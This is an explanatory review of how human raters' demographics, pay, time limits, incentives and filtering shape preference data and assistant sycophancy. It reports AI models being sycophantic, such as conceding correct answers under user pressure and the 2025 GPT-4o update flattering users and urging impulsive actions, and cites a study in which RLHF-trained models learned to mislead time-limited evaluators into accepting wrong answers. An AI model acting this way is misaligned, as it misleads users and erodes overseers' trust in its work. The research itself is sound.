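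Direct preference optimisation trains a model on which of two answers is better, so leniency alone need not matter. If a strict rater gives a curt answer 2 out of 5 and a warm answer 4, and a more lenient rater gives them 3 and 5, both ratings train the model to prefer the warm one. But a very lenient rater may give both answers 5. A tie provides no preference to learn from, so a group that produces many ties will change the model less, even if its members would choose the warm answer when forced to pick. If ties were the cause, the conservative and Black raters' models would score lower because they had learned less, not because their raters wanted a colder assistant.

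The published agreement figures don't resolve the puzzle about emotional awareness, because the paper doesn't report agreement by group for that dimension. On toxicity, Black raters agreed with one another more than White raters did (0.44 against 0.35), so their judgments there weren't unusually noisy. Agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among both men and women.

The AI scorer could also have produced the gap. If GPT-4o-mini grades emotional awareness by a standard closer to that of White liberals, a model that has accurately learned another group's standard will score lower. The researchers checked the scorer against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. The scorer is therefore reasonable by the experts' standards, but conservative or Black raters might not agree with it.

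A direct test would show conservatives and liberals answers from both trained models. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, the groups would have different standards. If both preferred the model trained on liberals' ratings, the conservatives' ratings had probably just given a weaker signal. A developer can fix a weak signal by asking people to choose between answers instead of scoring them, but if the groups have different standards, the developer has to decide whose to follow.

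#### How far the differences spread

Ali and colleagues' results suggest that a group's influence stays close to the qualities its members rated. They scored every model on both toxicity and emotional awareness. The women's and men's models, which were trained on toxicity ratings, didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness, and the models trained on emotional awareness ratings didn't differ significantly in toxicity. The study could have missed small effects.

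When everyone's ratings were combined, training models only on toxicity also raised their emotional awareness scores by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness directly. A developer who trains only for safety can therefore end up with a warmer assistant. The study tested just two dimensions, and raters may pass on habits that neither one captures. If one country's raters usually pick shorter answers or fewer bullet points, a model can learn that preference even from conversations about recipes, without anyone expressing an opinion on a sensitive subject.

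Commercial assistants might respond less to a change of raters than these models did. The seven models were small, and the researchers chose versions without the usual safety restrictions, which left a lot of toxicity for training to remove. The experiment also compared pools made up entirely of one group, while a real pool is mixed. If the effect grows in proportion to the mix, raising the share of liberals from 50% to 70% at the conservatives' expense would change the emotional-awareness score by about 0.01, or one answer in 100. (The same study found that the rating scale and the method of combining disagreements had larger effects on toxicity than the gender of the raters.)

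A small shift in ratings has larger consequences when they decide which of two finished models to release. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer the warmer model. That model wins with 51% of the vote if the first group makes up 60% of the pool, but loses with 49% if the group makes up 40%. Either way, every user gets the winning model, even though raters were almost evenly split. Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM partly so that researchers could study how the choice of raters affects the welfare of the wider population.

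#### What this implies for deference

None of these experiments measured deference. A sympathetic assistant can still correct the user, so a rise in emotional awareness might come with more agreement, less or no change. The dilemmas from Taubenfeld and colleagues don't show which, because they measure what action people recommend, not whether people want an assistant to endorse a mistaken belief.

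The toxicity ratings come a little closer to measuring sycophancy. Some of the prompts used by Ali and colleagues had a hostile premise, such as a question asking why Australian women are aggressive and stupid. The model's answer accepted the premise and offered reasons for it. That answer is both toxic and sycophantic, so a group that objects to it also penalises unwarranted agreement. But toxicity scores can't separate the two, since an answer can rudely disagree with the user or politely agree with something false.

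Measuring deference would take a different set of prompts. Researchers could ask two groups of raters to choose between answers that endorse a user's claim and answers that correct it, then train a copy of the same model on each group's choices. They could then test both copies on new claims, half of them true. The copy that endorsed more of the false claims would be the more sycophantic. Repeating the training with randomly formed groups would show how much of the difference between the copies came from group membership and how much from the particular people hired.

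## Whether raters reward agreement, and when

Deference is easier to study in existing preference data than in the experiments on demographic groups. Many prompts contain a claim that an answer can endorse or dispute, so researchers can check how often raters picked the endorsement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user doubted its answer. The developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback.

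### Agreement as one feature among many

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's early preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison became a number, φ, equal to 1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did. The researchers then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

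P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap broken into 23 parts. Each α measures how much raters reward one feature when the others are equal. The fitting procedure pulled each α toward zero, so a feature needed clear support in the data to get a large one. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs held back from the fitting, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

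Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of a rater's choice, though not always the strongest. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Between two otherwise equal answers, raters would choose the one that matched the user's beliefs at most about 56% of the time, a score gap of about 0.24. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

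The formula adds up the features separately, so an answer gets the same bonus for agreement whether the user is right or wrong. Raters who liked "yes, that's correct" only when it was correct could still produce a positive α for agreement. The separate truthfulness feature should account for some of this effect, but only as far as GPT-4 could recognise the truth in 2023. The large analysis therefore shows a mild preference for agreement, but not how much of it was unwarranted. In another test by Sharma and colleagues, people tended to prefer truthful corrections to well-written answers that confirmed a misconception, but sometimes chose the sycophantic answer.

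### When the user is right and when the user is wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta addressed this in October 2026 by checking the users' claims. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Anthropic's early data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 interactions that contained at least one claim. A language model labelled the validity of each claim and placed each answer on the seven-step agreeability scale. The researchers then calculated what they called the gap, which is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one minus how often it was less agreeable.

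| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in percentage points | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column follows from the others. When two answers differed in agreeability, Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's voters picked the more agreeable one equally often. The gap is larger in Anthropic's data only because fewer of its pairs were tied. A 59% win rate, close to the 60/40 split in the antibiotics example, corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36, compared with about 0.1 in Community Alignment. Scoring with two other AI graders gave gaps in the same direction, again smallest in Community Alignment.

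Unlike the estimates from Sharma and colleagues, these figures don't control for the answers' other qualities. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models. If the better model is also the more agreeable one, every vote for its clearer writing counts as a vote for agreement.

Splitting the data by the type and validity of the user's claim is more informative. The next table gives the gap in percentage points for each category.

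| User's claim | Anthropic's early data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
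| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about what the user is like | Too few examples | Too few examples | −7.7 |

A developer would want raters to reward agreement with valid claims. In Anthropic's data, the gap is largest for valid claims and shrinks to 3.4 points for invalid moral claims, such as a user insisting it was fine to read a friend's diary because the friend had been distant. In Community Alignment, raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, with the largest gap for these claims.

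Some of these categories may be small, since the researchers reported any with more than 100 examples. With only 100 examples, the margin of error on Chatbot Arena's +23.4 would be about 13 points either way, so its raters' preference for agreement would still be clear. But Community Alignment's −2.3 would be indistinguishable from zero. Its raters therefore don't appear to have rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims, but they may not have punished it either.

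#### What remains of the case against raters

Across all types of claim, preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and about equally likely in Community Alignment. Many people explain sycophancy by saying that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it, but if that were generally true, raters should prefer agreement by a clear margin in every dataset, especially when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data can encourage sycophancy, but only for particular combinations of claims, users and instructions.

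Chatbot Arena's votes on moral claims are one such combination. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user showed little openness to disagreement. Training on votes like these would reward an assistant for agreeing with the people least willing to hear a correction.

An assistant can also learn sycophancy from raters who usually choose the correction when the user is wrong. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs where the user is right and raters choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and 200 pairs where the user is wrong and raters choose the agreeing answer 40% of the time. Agreement wins 880 of the 1,200 comparisons, or 73%, so a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones gives agreement a bonus of about 1.0 for every kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this possibility and recommend checking how the data divide between valid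 and invalid claims before training on them. In this example, adding more prompts with mistaken users would help, but replacing the raters wouldn't.

### The rater's role

The raters' roles may explain much of this contrast. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowdworkers played the user in paid conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's focus on differing values may have led its raters to judge answers more by their values than by personal liking. That would make these raters' view of the conversation more like an outsider's.

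The results for invalid moral claims fit these roles. The gap is 23.4 points for real users, 3.4 for people playing the user, and −2.3 for the raters closest to outsiders. Someone who has just described a real quarrel may want to hear that they were right. A crowdworker who invented the quarrel has less reason to care, and an outsider can sympathise with the other person in it.

The results by stakes fit the same pattern. As the consequences of the claim rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data, and hardly changed in Community Alignment (1.0 to 1.8). When more depended on the answer, real users apparently wanted confirmation more, whereas paid crowdworkers became more careful.

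Role can't explain everything, though, because the gaps for Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data are almost identical on valid factual claims. The datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers, the raters' countries and the years of collection, any of which could affect the results. Separating the effect of role from these requires an experiment that controls what people read.

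### How much agreement users like

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, in the position of someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an assistant that took one of these two approaches.

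Participants in every experiment preferred the reply that endorsed the user's side. On a seven-point scale, people imagining a dispute rated its quality about 0.6 points higher in one experiment and 0.9 in the other, and people discussing a real conflict rated it about 0.5 points higher. They also trusted the endorsing assistant more and were more willing to return to it. People preferred agreement even when they were only pretending to be the user, which suggests that a personal stake doesn't fully explain the preference. These experiments don't show that pretending has a stronger effect than real involvement, because reading one reply to a set dispute is quite different from having a long chat about your own.

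Gender, use of AI and agreeableness affected people's ratings overall, but no measured trait significantly changed how strongly they preferred the endorsement. A developer therefore probably couldn't remove this bias by hiring more men or fewer frequent AI users. All the participants lived in the United States, so the experiments can't explain why Community Alignment's international pool behaved differently.

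Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support. Their results show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not how either compares with an ordinary assistant. Hall and Hart (2026) included an ordinary assistant. Lee (2026), in the Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes how 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model on its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, explained their thinking more fully and felt they had learned more. The default model had similar effects to the validating chatbot.

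In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and chose one to continue with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. This experiment resembles a rater's task more closely than the others because each person compared several assistants before choosing.

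#### A limit to the appeal of flattery

People seem to dislike getting less agreement than usual more than they enjoy getting extra. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model: a default with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

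About 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though it had been instructed to be respectful. They rated neither sycophantic version above the default. Only about 50 people used each version in each study, so the researchers could have missed a small preference for extra flattery, but they found no sign of a large one.

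Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra sycophancy could put people off. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest, how to share money and what to forecast for share prices, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary version of the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. For a more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it for a later decision, though the evidence for this was weaker. Since the ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already offer about as much validation as users want.

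The point at which raters find an answer too agreeable probably varies with the subject, since people may want more support after a quarrel than when dividing an investment. Because raters have such a limit, a pool's agreement bias also depends on the answers being compared. Raters may strongly prefer a typical, fairly agreeable answer to a blunt correction, but the same raters may have no preference between a fairly agreeable answer and a gushing one, or may prefer the fairly agreeable one. Developers therefore can't assume that a bias measured on one type of pair will apply to the other.

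Whether raters see one answer or several could also matter. Except in the experiment with three assistants, participants in these studies generally judged a conversation without seeing another assistant's answer. Raters who compare answers side by side can notice that one contradicts the other and may consider which is right. Experiments on single conversations may therefore overstate the agreement bias in pairwise preference data and be a better guide to thumbs-up ratings.

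### When the author of a prompt rates the answers

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic assistants when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. They don't test this, but offer it as a possible source of the bias whose effects they model mathematically. If the conjecture is right, a developer could reduce sycophancy without changing who is in the pool, by having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers.

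The argument is that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. A person who believes that antibiotics cure colds will tend to prefer an answer that says so, because it seems correct. People who write sincere prompts always share the mistakes in them, but other raters only sometimes do. Suppose that people who hold the belief pick the agreeing answer 80% of the time and people who know better pick it 30% of the time. If the prompt writers rate the answers, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons, a score gap of about 1.4. If independent raters do it and 40% of them hold the belief, the agreeing answer wins 50% and the gap disappears. But independent rating does little to correct for popular misconceptions. If 90% of the raters hold the belief, the agreeing answer still wins 75% of comparisons, a gap of about 1.1.

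Shapira and colleagues also describe a bias in which a rater may know that the user is wrong and still favour the answer that is more supportive or less embarrassing for the user. Raters can show this bias even when the user is a stranger, so having someone other than the user rate the answers would reduce it only if people protect their own feelings more than someone else's.

Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on the quality ratings, but endorsing the user's conduct raised them. If raters prefer kinder answers, they seem to be responding to the favourable verdict rather than the friendly wording. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes research on political and other opinions in which validation was the main reason people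 enjoyed talking to a sycophantic chatbot, while one-sided facts were the main reason their attitudes became more extreme.

The two biases can also reinforce each other. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who read an endorsement became more convinced that they were in the right. A rater who started out unsure could be persuaded by the agreeing answer and then prefer it because it seemed correct. Asking raters what they believe only after they have chosen would make this look like a mistaken belief they had held all along.

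#### A test of the conjecture

A test should vary authorship and belief separately. Researchers could ask people about common misconceptions, then have them write prompts that express their own views. Each prompt would go back to its author, half the time with a reliable explanation of the correct answer. It would also go to strangers who share the mistake, half of whom would also get the explanation. Everyone would choose between an answer that endorses the claim and one that corrects it. The table gives the percentage of raters who choose the endorsement in three invented sets of results.

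| Rater | Shared mistakes matter most | Authorship matters most | General kindness matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author who still holds the belief | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Author who has learned the correct answer | 35% | 75% | 70% |
| Stranger who still holds the belief | 75% | 45% | 70% |
| Stranger who has learned the correct answer | 30% | 40% | 65% |

In the first set of results, raters who learned the correct answer would choose endorsements 45 points less often, and whether they had written the prompt would hardly matter. The developer would need raters who know the subject, or would need to give raters the facts. In the second set, giving a prompt to a stranger instead of its author changes the rate by 35 points even when the two share the same beliefs, so independent rating would work well. In the third set, even well-informed strangers usually choose the endorsement. The conjecture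 would then be close to false, and the developer would have to change something other than who rates which prompt.

Each answer should come in a warm and a plain version, to show whether raters would accept a correction if it were kinder. The prompts should also include correct claims, because a rater who always picks the correction is no better than one who always picks the endorsement. The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's choices and compare the models on new prompts, since the conjecture is about trained systems as well as raters.

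A trial registered for May 2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, includes part of this design. Participants rate AI answers from zero to five stars, and the researchers plan to compare average ratings by whether the answers are correct and whether they agree. This would show whether people reward agreement or accuracy when the two conflict. Testing the conjecture would also require comparing authors with strangers.

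### User feedback in the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so they often have a personal interest in the answers they rate. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after training it with a new reward signal based on these ratings, among other signals. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

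OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

This could happen without any change in users' tastes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a correction one point above an endorsement, while user feedback scores the endorsement two points above the correction. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the correction wins by 0.4 points. If the split becomes 60/40, the endorsement wins by 0.2. The weight given to a group of raters can therefore matter as much as who belongs to it.

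The episode is weaker evidence about raters than it may seem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to the problem. In some cases, users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. The episode also can't confirm the author-as-rater conjecture, because it included no comparison with strangers' ratings of the same answers.

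Users' approval also affected the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The results suggested that users liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard evaluations looked good, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. A preference for agreement could have shaped the model during training and then made it look like an improvement in testing.

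The release finished on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI said in its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

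## How pay, time limits and quality checks affect ratings

ChatGPT users rate answers without pay and can stop whenever they like. Hired raters are paid, often work under time limits, and the company that hires them can reject their ratings or stop sending them work. These conditions can change which answer a rater picks even if the rater's taste stays the same.

### What raters notice when they hurry

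Raters paid a flat fee per item earn less per hour when they check answers carefully. A rater who gets 50 cents per comparison and takes a minute to pick the answer that looks better makes $30 an hour. Spending two more minutes on each comparison to look up a claim, such as whether antibiotics help with colds, cuts that to $10. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of ways to measure agreement between raters, warns that a flat fee per item rewards speed and that tight deadlines can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Hurried raters may agree because they all rely on the same superficial cues.

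Confidence is one cue that can influence ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone. When they checked a sample of the answers themselves, they found that crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in assertive answers. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality scores was 0.68.

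These crowdworkers were paying attention. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different question, raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. An attention check of this kind therefore wouldn't have caught the problem. But the study didn't vary pay or time, so it doesn't show that hurrying makes people trust confident answers more.

Raters' preference for confidence could make an assistant more or less deferential. They may rate confident agreement above a hedged correction, but also a confident correction above hesitant agreement. The effect depends on whether the base model tends to write more confidently when it agrees with users or when it corrects them.

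In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win approval, then asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Evaluators had three minutes for a question about a long passage, or ten minutes for a computer program. Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more answers and accepted far more of the wrong ones.

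| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Ratings made without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

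Evaluators had the same time limits before and after training, so the limits alone don't explain why they missed more errors afterward. The first reward model also learned from people who had no time limit, and it did as much damage as the one based on Chatbot Arena. Paying for accuracy didn't prevent the problem either. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage question and $1.50 for a wrong one. The experiment shows that training for approval can make errors harder to spot in the time people have, but not how much more time would help.

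*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time people had in an experiment with nearly 400 participants. Those with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information. The participants weren't rating answers to train a model, but raters also have to judge whether a claim deserves trust.

Faster judgments aren't always worse, though. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two answers and 4.73 minutes to score with a rubric, yet the comparisons were better at identifying the higher-quality answer. Raters picked it 66.9% of the time, about 17 points above chance. Roughly 11 of those points were associated with length, but the better answers in this dataset were usually longer, so raters may have been recognising real quality. Quick cues such as length work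 badly when an answer is long, fluent and wrong.

### Bonuses for agreeing with other raters

A platform can't easily check whether raters honestly report which tone they prefer. One cheap substitute is to pay them for agreeing with one another. Suppose a rater prefers the answer that corrects the antibiotics plan, but expects 70% of colleagues to pick the one that endorses it. If the platform pays ten cents when the rater's choice matches a randomly chosen colleague's, the rater can expect to earn an average of three cents by reporting honestly and seven by conforming.

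If 30 of 100 raters prefer the correction but half of those 30 vote with the majority instead, the recorded split goes from 70/30 to 85/15. The score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula doubles, from about 0.85 to 1.73. The data also look more reliable, because two randomly chosen raters agree about 75% of the time instead of 58%. A platform can create the same incentive without a bonus by dropping raters who often disagree with the majority.

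The bonus gives each rater a reason to match the majority they expect. If most raters privately prefer corrections but believe that their colleagues prefer agreement, the bonus can lead most of them to record a preference for agreement.

#### Payment rules that try to reward honesty

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one for comparisons. Suppose a rater compares answers A and B, one colleague compares C with B, and another compares C with A. If the rater reports that A is better, they earn a bonus if the first colleague preferred C to B and pay an equal penalty if the second preferred C to A. A rater who really finds A better has some reason to think B is weak and A is strong, so they should expect the bonus more often than the penalty. If everyone clicks the first answer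 listed, the bonus and penalty cancel out.

Chen, Feng and Yu prove that a rater earns the most by being honest if the other raters are honest. Their proof assumes the answers have an underlying order of quality that each rater sees imperfectly, so a rater's own preference is evidence of what others will prefer.

That assumption fails for raters who know they are in the minority. Suppose A corrects the user, B agrees and C does a little of both. Seventy per cent of colleagues rank B first and A last, and the rest rank them the other way round. A rater who honestly reports that A beats B gets the bonus 30% of the time and the penalty 70% of the time. Reporting that B beats A reverses those chances, so the rater still earns more by conforming. The rule works well against careless clicking but poorly for raters who know that most colleagues disagree with them.

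The rule may still work reasonably well across a whole pool. When its designers applied it to people's recorded sushi preferences, where tastes differ, it still favoured honest reports overall. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) also used sushi preferences and found generally favourable results for a related rule that compares whole rankings. Both tests calculated what existing preferences would have earned, so they don't show how people respond to the payments.

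The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers playing a simple peer-prediction game quickly coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. Workers with no financial incentive to be truthful reported more truthfully. However, honest reporting in that game took no effort, unlike checking a long answer.

Most of these rules make honesty the best way to get a high average score, but if a platform pays a bonus only to raters above a cutoff, a rater might do better with a riskier strategy. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which honesty gives a rater the best chance of clearing any cutoff.

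### Raters who want to influence the model

Some raters may care more about the finished assistant than about the fee. Suppose nine raters pick the warmer of two answers 50% of the time, and a tenth would honestly pick it 60% of the time. If all ten rate honestly, the average is 51%. The tenth rater can raise it to 55%, closer to the 60% they want, by picking the warmer answer every time.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make an existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad model. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. The researchers also prove that, with 40 raters, the worst-case result of any strategyproof method is at most one-fortieth as good for the raters on average as the best possible model. The proof relies on a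 theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

Their partial solution uses the median of the raters' estimated preferences. In the example with ten raters, the median stays at 50% whether the tenth rater is honest or exaggerates. Under further assumptions about the data, raters then have only a small incentive to misreport.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to raters exaggerating their preferences. If raters can change only which answer they favour, and not how strongly, standard training approaches a strategyproof voting rule. These results concern what could happen. A hired rater who doesn't know which model they are training has little opportunity to steer it, while volunteers and voters on a public website have more reason to try.

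### When a filter removes noise and when it removes dissent

Developers and researchers also discard ratings they consider unreliable. This can narrow the range of tastes in the pool, as a screening test at recruitment can.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report that removing the less consistent half of raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They used data from *PluriHarms* by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. On average, the more consistent half rated the prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half.

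The paper's summary describes filtering as shifting the average rating by more than 13 points, but this is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In the appendix's simulation of five-rater panels, the verdict changes on 17 of 150 prompts (11%) when only consistent raters vote, and on 11 prompts when only inconsistent raters vote. Adding the two counts gives 18.7%, close to the headline figure.

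The definition of "inconsistent" matters even more. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A low ratio counts as consistent, and a ratio of about 1 suggests weak or absent preferences. The next table shows invented ratings from two people for a mild, a moderate and a severe request on each theme.

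| Theme | Rater who judges by topic | Rater who judges by request |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 90, 90, 90 | 10, 50, 90 |
| Privacy | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 50, 90 |

The first rater has a ratio of zero, which counts as perfectly consistent, even though they ignore how serious each request is. The second has a ratio above 1, although they apply the same standard throughout. A filter based on this ratio would keep the first rater and remove the second. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so the filter may remove some careful raters from the real data along with the erratic ones.

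Asking people to rate the same thing twice gives better evidence of noise. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points when the two prompts made essentially the same request in different words. A developer can check for this noise by repeating a few items later in the job. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 rating job would cost $250.

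Repeating questions doesn't penalise raters for holding unpopular views, since it compares their answers only with their own earlier ones. It can still remove people who are torn between two answers, and it misses people who misunderstand the task in a consistent way.

Other filters combine several signs. *PhyGround* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, removed 107 of its 459 raters because each showed several signs together. These included nearly constant scores, identical scores on every question about a video, large differences from other raters, and never playing the video. Raters weren't removed for disagreement alone.

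*Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one known to perform better, and treats a preference for the better model's answers as a sign of reliability. This avoids comparing raters with one another, but it relies on the developer's idea of "better". If the stronger model is also blunter, a user who sincerely prefers gentle answers will look unreliable.

Before discarding raters who fail a quality check, a developer could look at which answers they prefer. If they choose the gentler answer half the time and often choose differently when shown the same pair again, the check is probably removing noise. If they choose the gentler answer 80% of the time and make the same choices again, the check is removing a minority judgment.

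### Raters who use AI tools

A rater in a hurry can ask a chatbot which answer is better. The dataset then records the chatbot's choice as a human preference. If many raters use the same chatbot, they will agree with one another more, so a filter based on agreement would tend to keep their ratings.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* found that AI access sometimes made people's judgments worse. Among participants with enough time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The researchers suggest that participants relied on the model instead of forming their own judgments, but they advise caution because the effect was modest.

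Measuring how AI help affects preference data would require separate groups to rate the same answers with and without it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used a similar design for labelling quotations, in which some people saw a language model's suggestions and others worked without them.

### Working conditions and what they might do to an assistant

An AFP story published by Dawn as *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) described the human work behind generative AI as poorly paid and exhausting. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American union CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards among US workers' complaints. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) calls such work largely precarious and invisible. The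 groups behind the last two sources campaign on these issues, and all three sources cover many kinds of data work besides choosing between an assistant's answers.

A Chinese-language feature on the news site Ifeng (2026) follows Katya, a former journalist and content marketer who found work through Mercor, a company that supplies training data. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. Her first project stopped two days after she started and was later cancelled. She got another offer days later, and the introductory call took place 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening. The job included judging whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate in conversations with real users. Worried about losing this work too, she kept going until she had to sleep.

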